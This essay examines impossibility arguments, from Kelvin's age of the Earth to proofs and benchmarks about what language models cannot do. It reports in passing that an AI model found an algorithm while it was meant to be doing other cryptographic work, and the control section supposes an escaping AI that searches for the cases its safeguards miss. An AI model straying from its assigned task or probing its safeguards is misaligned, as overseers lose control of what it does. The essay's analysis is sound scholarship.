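The tests with falling balls described earlier suggest that careful measurement will not necessarily expose a missing cause, even eventually. The statisticians Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan found the same in 2014 with a simpler example. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) describes it as a "simple machine" that turns effort into work. Someone who does not know about friction wants to find out how much work the machine would deliver per unit of effort if it ran perfectly.

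Suppose that the perfect figure is 0.65, and that with friction an effort of $x$ actually produces $0.65x/(1 + x/20)$ units of work. The experimenter takes eleven readings at efforts evenly spaced from 0 to 4, each with a random error of about 0.01, and fits a straight line through zero. The slope is about 0.56, give or take 0.003. With a hundred times as many readings, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.0003 but the slope would hardly move, so the experimenter would be far more confident in a figure that was still well below 0.65.

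The usual remedy is to add a term for whatever the model has left out:

$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a reading, $\beta$ is the slope, $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error and $\delta$ is the model discrepancy, the difference between the model and reality. The experimenter does not know the shape of $\delta$, so lets it be any reasonably smooth curve, as likely to lie above zero as below. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), an earlier talk by O'Hagan, reports that this makes the range for the slope much wider, but that the range still misses the true value. The experimenter cannot tell from the readings how much of the curve comes from the slope and how much from the discrepancy. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the right answer only when they included realistic knowledge about what was missing.

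Kelvin's position was similar. A general allowance for unknown causes would have improved his estimate by widening its range, but it would not have shown that the Earth was likely to be older rather than younger. For that he needed to know something about the missing cause. Convection can only make an old Earth look young, just as friction can only reduce the machine's output. Perry's crude model was therefore more useful than general scepticism about physics.

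### Two hardness conjectures refuted in 2026

Computer science recently provided a good test of these ideas. In the 3SUM problem, you must determine whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, so twice as many numbers take four times as long. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP), you must find the shortest route between every two places in a network of $n$ places, which takes about $n^3$ steps with methods that date back to 1962. After decades of trying, researchers had sped up these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of $n$. Many therefore adopted the hypotheses that no method could reduce the exponents 2 and 3.

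Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) by solving 3SUM in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps and APSP in about $n^{2.9995}$.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into questions about triangles in a network. The network has two large groups of $N$ points each and a small group of $D$ points. Given a list of pairs, each with one point from each large group, the task is to count the points in the small group that connect to both members of each pair. Checking $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ pairs one at a time takes $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps. Fast matrix multiplication takes about $N^2$ steps, but it computes the answer for every possible pair, including those not on the list. The new algorithm adapts a 1982 matrix multiplication method that breaks the work into a branching tree of small products, and it skips branches used only for unlisted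 pairs. Enough of the listed pairs share branches to reduce the total to about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps.

The algorithm's main ingredients were more than forty years old, so it was a neglected possibility more than an unconceivable one. Researchers had thought that matrix multiplication helped only when they wanted all the answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the algorithm without human input while it was supposed to be checking and improving some cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result. The long search had failed because the method was hard to find, the possibility that Dawid and colleagues warned about.

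The evidence for the hypotheses had also looked broader than it was. Dozens of other problems, from comparing tree diagrams to finding the second-shortest route through a network, had resisted improvement too. But researchers had proved that many of them were equivalent to 3SUM or APSP, so a faster method for one would give a faster method for the rest. They had taken these equivalences as signs that all the problems were hard, but the same equivalences extended the new algorithm from one problem to the next. Similarly, the geologists' estimates of 100 million years had looked like more independent support for Kelvin than they were.

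For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2 percent of the steps, and that ignores enormous constant factors. Even without those factors, $n$ would need more than 370 digits before the number of steps fell by half. The hypothesis was that the exponent could not be reduced at all, so any reduction refutes it. Someone who had claimed only that nobody would solve 3SUM much faster in practice would still be right. The authors expect better exponents, but so far the precise limit proposed for 3SUM has proved only very slightly wrong, whereas Kelvin's final limit for the Earth was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

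Many related hypotheses are unaffected. One holds that testing whether a logical formula with $n$ variables can be true takes about $2^n$ steps in the worst case, as trying every combination would. There had been signs that 3SUM was a weaker case. For $n$ numbers, any method that tests only three at a time provably needs about $n^2$ tests. But in 2019 researchers showed that roughly $n \log^2 n$ tests are enough if each can involve up to six numbers, not counting the work of choosing the tests. Nobody has found a comparable result for the logical problem.

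### Limits that cover every mechanism

The theorem about tests on three numbers is still true, but it does not apply to the new algorithm, which does not work by such tests. Other proofs show that APSP takes about $n^3$ steps for any method that only adds distances and picks the smaller of two, and these do not apply to the new algorithm either. A proved limit on one kind of method can therefore be correct without limiting other methods.

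Some limits apply to every method. Any algorithm for APSP has to write down a table of $n^2$ distances, so it cannot take fewer than about $n^2$ steps. Kelvin's case against Lyell's self-renewing chemical heat relied on a limit of this kind. He did not need to know which reactions Lyell had in mind, because no cycle inside the Earth can replace energy lost to space. The later discoveries of radioactivity, fusion and mantle convection would not have made Lyell's cycle possible, because uranium decays, the Sun is using up its hydrogen, and convection only moves heat about.

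| Claim | Grounds | What the grounds cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth cannot renew its own heat for ever | Laws of energy | Every mechanism | Stands |
| The Earth is under 400 million years old | Cooling of solid rock | Conduction only | False |
| The Sun is under 500 million years old | Sources of heat known in 1862 | A list of sources | False |
| 3SUM takes about $n^2$ steps | Decades of failed attempts | Methods people had tried | False |
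| 3SUM takes about $n^2$ tests on three numbers | Proof | One kind of method | Stands, but other methods avoid it |
| APSP takes at least about $n^2$ steps | Size of the answer | Every method | Stands |

Limits that cover everything are usually loose. APSP cannot take fewer than $n^2$ steps, but the best method takes almost $n^3$, and nobody knows where in between the true figure lies. The Earth's total heat and its present rate of loss allow an age of several billion years. Kelvin lowered this to 400 million by adding a premise about how the heat travels. People generally want a tighter limit than the general law provides, so they add premises of this kind, which introduce the completeness assumption.

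A universal limit also applies only to the task it describes. Any algorithm that writes out all $N^2$ entries of a matrix product takes at least $N^2$ steps. The new algorithm takes fewer because it leaves most of the entries out. A universal limit is also only as secure as the law behind it. Conservation of energy is about as secure as anything in science. When radium seemed to give out heat without end, most physicists kept the law and looked for the store of energy. It turned out to be in the atoms, though Kelvin had looked for it in the ether.

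Anyone, including the inventor of a perpetual motion machine, can object to any limit by saying that an unknown mechanism may exist. Ord and colleagues consider a version of this problem, asking whether we should worry that dropping a pencil will destroy the world if no safety argument is certain. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two worries cancel out. An unknown mechanism matters when there is some reason to expect one and to expect it to act in a particular direction. Evidence from the rocks gave the geologists who resisted Kelvin such a reason, and Perry went further by naming a mechanism.

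It is hard to say how often careful impossibility arguments fail. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky lists some scepticism that was correct, such as scientists' doubts about the spoon-bender Uri Geller and about "hydrinos", a supposed low-energy form of hydrogen. He also mentions people who made up their reasons for thinking that human flight was impossible. But the only other famous case he could think of offhand in which careful pessimism had turned out wrong was Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age. That suggests such cases are rare, although one person's memory is a poor sample. People remember Kelvin because he was so eminent and so wrong, and they mostly forget impossibility arguments that were right, including several of his.

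Kelvin was right that neither ordinary fuel nor falling meteors could power the Sun, and that the Earth's heat was not left over from a passage through a hot region of space. In each case he took one proposed cause and showed that its consequences did not fit the facts. His upper limits on the ages of the Earth and the Sun, including the one he based on the Earth's rotation, were much harder to justify, because each would hold only if he had excluded every cause that could make the true age greater.

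## Mathematical arguments that current AI designs cannot do something

Proofs about what AI can never do also depend on the assumption that their description of the AI system is complete. Each starts from a simplified description, and its conclusion may fail for a real system that can do something the description leaves out.

Most of these proofs concern language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train a language model on a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model writes an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and then predicting the next. The first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model that imitates text in general. Post-training then adjusts it to answer questions and follow instructions.

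In the 1980s, the leading language models were trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such a model must often fail, using two sentences as an example. One begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and should end with "her mind", while the other begins with "He" instead and should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word in both sentences, so if the two beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More training cannot help, but later designs avoid this limit because they can use earlier words.

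### What a transformer can do in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates all the lists at the same time, using a step called attention to bring in information from other tokens. A long question goes through the same number of layers as a short one, so one pass allows only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however many calculations happen in parallel.

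Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a simple kind of circuit can do anything a transformer does in one pass, provided the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Each gate in the circuit checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are on. A longer input may need more gates, but the longest chain of gates between input and output stays the same length. The problems that these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, and such a transformer cannot solve any problem outside this class in one pass.

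Counting and multiplication are in TC⁰, but other problems seem to need a chain of steps that grows with the input. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through each swap in turn. If some widely believed conjectures about classes of problems are true, no transformer can find the ball in one pass for lists of every length. Under such conjectures, a transformer also cannot solve every system of linear equations, or check every sentence against every possible grammar, in one pass.

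*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than any practical model uses, so more precise arithmetic would not help. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, more speculatively, that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Developers need that parallelism to train very large models, so switching to another equally parallel design may not avoid these limits.

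But the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and a large transformer might follow a short list of swaps correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal also pointed out that a transformer that reads its own earlier output falls outside their formal model. Ordinary language models do this when they generate text, since they add each token they produce to the text before predicting the next one.

### What chain of thought adds

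A model that uses chain of thought writes out intermediate steps before answering. For the five cups, it can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a single pass can easily compute it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps. They showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. Each token records what the machine has just done, and attention lets the transformer look up what the machine last wrote at a given place. A transformer that writes $t$ tokens can therefore do at least as much as a Turing machine can in $t$ steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce what the transformer does with $t$ tokens on an input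 of length $n$ in about $t^2 + n^2$ steps.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the cups |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets |
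| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Most everyday computer calculations run in polynomial time.

Reading back its own text can also help a model with much easier problems. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which answered without a chain of thought, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Counting is in TC⁰, so V3's failure does not illustrate the theorem. It probably has more to do with these models receiving words in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters.

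The exchange between Kelvin and Perry had much the same structure. Kelvin's formula is right for conduction, but convection can also carry heat. The 2022 theorem is likewise right for a single pass, but a model can continue a computation through the text it writes. Kelvin already knew about convection, and language models had always taken their own output as input. A looser limit remains in both cases. Convection cannot bring up more heat than the Earth contains, and the length of a chain of thought limits how much sequential computation it can do.

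Kelvin never answered the argument about convection, but Merrill and Sabharwal said in their first paper that their limit left out a mechanism, and they worked out its effect in their second, a little over a year later. They also proved how much the mechanism adds, whereas Perry could only show what would follow if the Earth's interior had certain properties.

The second theorem also has gaps. It applies to a slightly idealised transformer, and it shows that suitable internal settings exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also thought that the number of passes needed for the last row of the table would probably be impractical for a large model. The original limit still holds in 2026 for answers that a model gives without writing anything down first. But it is no longer a good reason to say that language models cannot reason in many steps, because leading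 models now write long chains of thought and can run programs.

### Counting a model's operations

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes the same omission, which is harder to excuse because the paper appeared almost two years after the result on chain of thought. A hallucination usually means a plausible but false statement by a language model. Sikka and Sikka argue that hallucination is unavoidable on any task that requires more computation than the model performs.

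Sikka and Sikka start from the fact that a transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic for an input of a given length. For $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, they estimate about $N^2 d$ operations. The small model Llama-3.2-3B, for example, always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem. A 1965 theorem shows that, for any time budget, some problems need more time. They conclude that a model will hallucinate whenever a prompt contains a task that takes about $n^3$ steps or more, where $n$ is less than $N$. They apply the same conclusion to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions.

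The budget covers the input, but a model makes another pass for every token it writes. The first example is listing every string of a given length, which takes exponentially many steps because there are exponentially many strings. A model that listed them all would make at least one pass per string, so its computation would grow with the task. Like any computer, it would eventually run out of room.

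Their second example is matrix multiplication, in which the usual method for two square tables with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ steps. But a prompt that contains both tables has at least $2n^2$ tokens. For tables with 100 rows, the usual method takes about a million multiplications, whereas $N^2$ is at least 400 million. By the paper's own count, a single pass therefore has more than enough operations. (It might still fail, because the operations have to be of the right kind and in the right order.)

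They also assume that a problem requires as many steps as a known method takes to solve it. One of their examples of a cubic task is the standard algorithm for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. As described earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams have since proved that this problem does not need a full $n^3$ steps.

Sikka and Sikka also claim that agents cannot reliably check each other's work. They say that to verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with about $10^{17}$ others. That is true only if the agent uses no shortcuts, a condition they state. A method published in 1962 builds up the best route from the best partial routes and takes roughly $20^2 \times 2^{20}$, or 420 million, steps. An agent could write a program that does this in seconds. For many other problems, checking an answer is much easier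 than finding it. For example, multiplying the factors of a large number together is much easier than finding them.

Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that chain of thought lets models escape the limit. The first is that each step still has the same limited complexity, but the 2023 theorem shows that many simple steps can add up to any polynomial-time computation. The second is that models can write far fewer tokens than some tasks need, which is true and is their best point. Any machine with a fixed computing budget will fail on large enough cases of a hard enough problem. They also accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", so their theorem has little bearing on current agents, which call models repeatedly and use other software.

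### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that models that write one token at a time are doomed to go wrong on long answers. Suppose that every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and that an answer never recovers once this has happened. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

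If one token in a hundred is a fatal mistake, a 100-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that each token is equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that nothing ever corrects them. The last of these is the completeness assumption. To see how much depends on it, suppose that an answer that has gone wrong has a probability $r$ of getting back on course at each step. If $p_n$ is the chance of being on course after $n$ steps, then

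$$p_{n+1} = (1-e)\,p_n + r\,(1-p_n)$$

and, starting from a correct position,

$$p_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

This is LeCun's formula when $r$ is zero, but when $r$ is positive, the chance levels off at $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling to zero.

A weaker form of correction checks each step right after the model takes it. The check catches most mistakes, and the model can then redo those steps, but any mistake the check misses is never found. The table compares the two for an error rate of 1 in 100.

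| Steps | No correction | Checks catch 99 percent of mistakes | 1 in 10 chance of recovery at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 91% |
| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 36% | 91% |

Checks that miss a fixed share of mistakes only delay the decline, but a steady chance of recovery stops it. A reliable test of the finished answer also helps a great deal. With such a test, a model that gets 5 percent of its attempts right has a 99 percent chance of finding a right answer within 90 independent attempts.

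Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, allow a rough test of LeCun's argument. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

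In March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. If the older models had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, that chance was about 1 in 87, and they would finish a 27-hour task once in 134 million attempts. To succeed half the time, as the newer models do, they would need a chance of about 1 in 2,300.

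LeCun's formula is consistent with this, because $e$ may differ between models. But if $e$ can fall by a factor of 27 in 20 months, the formula alone sets no limit on future models. LeCun also needed the premise that $e$ could not keep falling under the current design, and he had no proof of that.

The pattern of failures does not fit the formula well either. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures and the tasks were equally hard, almost all the tasks should have had mixed results. With six attempts at each task, METR's usual number, GPT-5 would succeed every time on only about 1 task in 64 and fail every time on about as many. It seems to have failed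 mostly because it could not do certain tasks, not because a small risk of error added up.

The horizons are only approximate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide partly because METR had few very long tasks. METR (2026) thought that errors in the human times might justify cutting the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed their doubling time by less than 10 percent.

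Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Despite these doubts about the measurements, the assumption of a fixed error rate still fails. Even if the true horizon were 11 hours instead of 27, the error rate implied by a one-hour horizon would allow only one success in about 2,000 attempts at an 11-hour task.

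The best defence of LeCun is that METR's horizons come from tasks where mistakes are easy to find. When a program crashes or fails a test, the model can detect the error and try again. Much other work gives no such signal. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizon estimates based on METR's work with company data on real research tasks. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

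This fits the formula with recovery. When a model can find its mistakes, $r$ is high and long tasks are possible. Otherwise $r$ is low and errors build up much as LeCun predicted. Models trained to check their own work still write one token at a time, which is the feature LeCun blamed, though they could be seen as partly the redesign he asked for.

### Proofs that false statements are inevitable

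In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a proof that covers every design, including ones nobody has invented. They represent the truth as a function $f$ that assigns one correct answer to every possible question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof makes a list of models and a list of questions, and then chooses a truth that contradicts them all. If the first model answers "yes" to the first question, let the correct answer be "no". Choose an answer to the second question that differs from the second model's, and so on. In symbols,

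$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$th question and $h_i$ the $i$th model. Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. If the answer to each question must also differ from those of all earlier models on the list, every model gets infinitely many wrong. Any single program is a list of one, so the result holds for every program that a computer can run.

The theorem is correct, so nobody can honestly promise a model that answers every possible question correctly. But it allows the correct answers to be chosen so that the models fail, and it does not show whether anyone would ever ask the questions they get wrong. It applies equally to pocket calculators and search engines.

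Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version, in which every model fails on the same fixed truth. They also prove that suitable training can still make the probability of a false answer as small as we like. The two results are compatible because the infinitely many questions a model gets wrong can be extremely unlikely to come up. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many questions, but users would be very unlikely to ask any of them.

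This second theorem is no better as a guide to real models. It requires enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the questions will be. Suzuki and colleagues do not assume that the truth follows any pattern, so "enough" could mean data that covers almost every likely question. There are about $9\times10^{42}$ 30-character strings of letters and spaces. Real models rely on patterns to answer questions they have never seen, and neither theorem measures how well they do this.

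Kalai and colleagues come closer to real training. They ask how often a base model will state falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The test is a half-and-half mix of true statements and random plausible errors. If the classifier mislabels a fraction $m$ of the mix, the model's own rate of false statements is at least

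$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated model gives probabilities that match how often things occur, as a good weather forecaster does.

If a birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The classifier can do no better than chance, so $m$ is about one half, and a calibrated model that names a date will nearly always be wrong. To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. Their exact formula for a billion training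 examples gives 19 percent minus $\delta$.

The result depends on calibration, but not on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but pretraining would penalise it for imitating the training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Post-training can change how a model behaves when it is unsure.

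They argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with 60 percent confidence in an answer then gains 0.6 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, the same guess would lose 3 points on average, and guessing would improve the expected score only above 90 percent confidence. They propose stating such penalties in the instructions of ordinary tests.

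The word "hallucination" also means different things in different proofs. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the framework behind the earlier version of Kalai's result, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a new and correct proof. Sikka and Sikka also count right answers as hallucinations if the model reached them without carrying out the task properly. A proof that hallucination is unavoidable in one of these senses does not show that false statements are unavoidable.

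The theorems do little to predict actual rates, which varied widely among models in measurements from autumn 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted how often each model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 percent, both at maximum effort. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 guessed less often, with Carbon at 11 percent, on high effort, and Argon at 4 percent.

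The highest rate is about 15 times the lowest, though the same theorems apply to all four models. If two models each knew the answers to 60 percent of a set of questions, one that guessed on 59 percent of the rest would give about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions, while one that guessed on 4 percent would give fewer than two. Some errors will remain, but a user deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how many.

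### Intelligence in general

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the much broader claim that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data, because the computing required would grow out of all proportion to the complexity of the situations involved. They imagined an engineer with perfect data on human behaviour and any possible learning method. The engineer has to find a program whose behaviour resembles a person's noticeably more often than it would by chance. The proof shows that a general method for doing this efficiently would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

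This argument covers every learning method, but it is missing a premise. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy pointed out that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. Learning may be intractable for some possible distributions but tractable for the one that people actually produce. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in the worst case, but programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities.

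Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of pattern they find more easily than others. Human behaviour probably has a lot of structure that such systems can exploit. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, which suggests that writing, at least, is not one of the worst cases.

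In defence of van Rooij and colleagues, nobody has proved that human behaviour as a whole is easy to learn, and success on short texts may not carry over to more complex situations. Their theorem is a good reason not to assume that a large enough dataset will always suffice. But it does not show that human-level AI is out of reach, because nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

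In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence depends on the brain and nervous system, a complex system that mathematics cannot model adequately. Computers can run only mathematical models, so they conclude that no computer can have general intelligence. They are right that some complex systems cannot be predicted exactly over the long term. But they also assume that intelligence requires an accurate model of the human system, and that future mathematics will be no better at modeling it.

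The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport rejected both assumptions in a review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* Rapaport wrote that the book shows at most that such a model is impractical with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. He also argued that the book does not rule out theories of other kinds, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary or even unhelpful. The objection about other kinds of theories would also apply to Kelvin's list of possible heat sources for the Sun. The point about perfection seems stronger in 2026 than when the book came out, because language models now translate, write programs and prove theorems without containing a detailed model of a human brain.

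### Control of advanced AI

Impossibility arguments can also make AI look more dangerous. Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy collected many of them in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023), a survey of theorems that bear on safety. They sorted the theorems into five groups by whether the obstacle comes from deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs or intractability. They found that some were too specific, or had hidden assumptions that limited their use. They concluded that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100 percent security, which is a much weaker claim than that control must fail.

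*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, gives a deductive argument that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Adding an instruction to do harm at the end of any harmless computation produces a program that is harmful exactly when the computation finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell whether any computation will finish, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

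This proof covers every checker, but only for the task of judging every possible program correctly. A real checker could block any program that it cannot prove safe. It would then block some harmless programs, just as a cautious language model sometimes says "I don't know" when its guess would have been right. Developers could also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to analyse, or stop every program after a fixed time. To conclude from the theorem that nobody can control advanced AI, one has to assume that control requires a correct verdict on every possible program.

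A defender could reply that rare exceptions matter more here than for hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues could treat an infinite set of failures as negligible because they assumed questions arrive with fixed probabilities. A highly capable AI trying to escape might search for exactly the cases its safeguards handle badly, however rarely they arise by chance. This is a good reason not to rely on a low average failure rate. But the argument depends on how well the AI can search, what its goals are and how many cases the safeguards miss, and none of these follows from Turing's theorem.

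## Test results used as evidence of what AI cannot do

Theorems about what models can compute predict little about how often real models fail, so sceptics more often rely on test results. A test shows that particular models, with particular instructions, got particular questions wrong. To conclude that the design cannot do the task, you have to rule out every other possible explanation for the failure.

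A model may fail a test because a question has no right answer or the marking rejects good ones. It may also fail because of how the testers used it, and a different prompt, more room to write or a calculator might have been enough. The model might also be too small, or its developers might not have trained it for this kind of task. Testing many models helps only if they differ in these respects. If they were all trained in much the same way, ten failures are hardly better evidence than one. The best evidence that the model's design causes the failure would be a known mechanism that no training can change, plus experiments in which the failure persists across different training, sizes and tools.

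### Planning with blocks

Blocksworld is an old puzzle in AI research. Coloured blocks stand on a table in stacks, and a hand can pick up one block at a time if nothing is on top of it. The task is to list the moves that turn one arrangement into another. Ordinary software can check whether a plan works, so no person has to judge the answers.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University included the puzzle in a set of tests called *PlanBench* (2022). They wrote that language models were "pretty ineffective" at such reasoning "as of right now", and offered the tests as a way to track progress.

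Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models 600 planning problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third. They also disguised the problems by swapping the familiar words for misleading ones, so that picking up a block became "attacking" it. The disguise makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, but GPT-4 solved at most 26 of the disguised problems. A worked example that explained each move raised this to 54, and raised its score on the undisguised problems only from 206 to 214. GPT-3 solved 122 of the undisguised problems after extra training on a separate set of 1,000.

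Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) then made a much stronger claim in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They thought that models approximately retrieve plans from their training text. They also argued from the models' design that a model cannot be reasoning in any principled way, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. In a footnote, they dismissed chain of thought on the grounds that it changes the original prompt or training.

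In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on the same 600 problems for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The table gives each model's best score with at most one worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Solved, plain wording | Solved, disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 |
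| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4o solved none of the 600 disguised problems. By the usual statistics, its true success rate was very probably below 0.5 percent, but that bound accounts only for chance variation with one model and one prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had made o1 from a modified GPT-4o, and o1-preview solved 317 of the same problems, also without an example.

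The main change was that OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts. Better models of the older kind had improved steadily on the plain problems but barely on the disguised ones. Size was not the obstacle. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, did exceptionally well on both versions of a similar set of puzzles. It typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised puzzle.

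Valmeekam and colleagues responded by calling o1 a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", which let them repeat in their title that language models still can't plan. The distinction has some basis, since o1's training was new. But o1 still writes one token at a time, and nothing suggests that each token takes longer on a hard problem, so the argument from constant time per token should have ruled out planning by o1 too. The group had also found that chain of thought hardly helped, but had tested it only by prompting models that nobody had trained to use it well.

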